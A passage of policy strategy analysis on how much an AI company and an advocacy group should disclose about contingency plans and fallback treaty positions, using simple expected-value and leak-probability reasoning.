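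So the company should publish most of the plan, including what would trigger it, who would decide, and which safeguards the company would keep in any case. It can show the annex to an auditor and a government. It should also say that it would still prefer a slowdown and describe what it is doing to get one. Otherwise, rivals will read the plan as a decision to race.

The group has almost no technical secrets, but its willingness to accept the weaker treaty would be a surprise. An official who was prepared to agree to a ban might offer the weaker treaty instead once the group admitted this. Suppose the group values a ban at 10 and the weaker treaty at 6, and has a 20% chance of winning a ban if it keeps quiet. Silence then has an expected value of 2. If publishing the fallback ruled out a ban, it would be worthwhile only if the weaker treaty then had more than a one-in-three chance.

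The group can keep its draft secret fairly easily while only its staff have seen it, but then nobody else can act on it. If it shows the draft to 20 officials and each has a 5% chance of leaking it, a leak is more likely than not. A sensible compromise is to publish the parts that a ban and the weaker treaty share, such as a register of chips and a corps of inspectors, and to withhold the minimum terms until officials have clearly rejected a ban. Before the first private meeting, the group should state in the draft that it still wants a ban and why, in case the draft leaks to a journalist.
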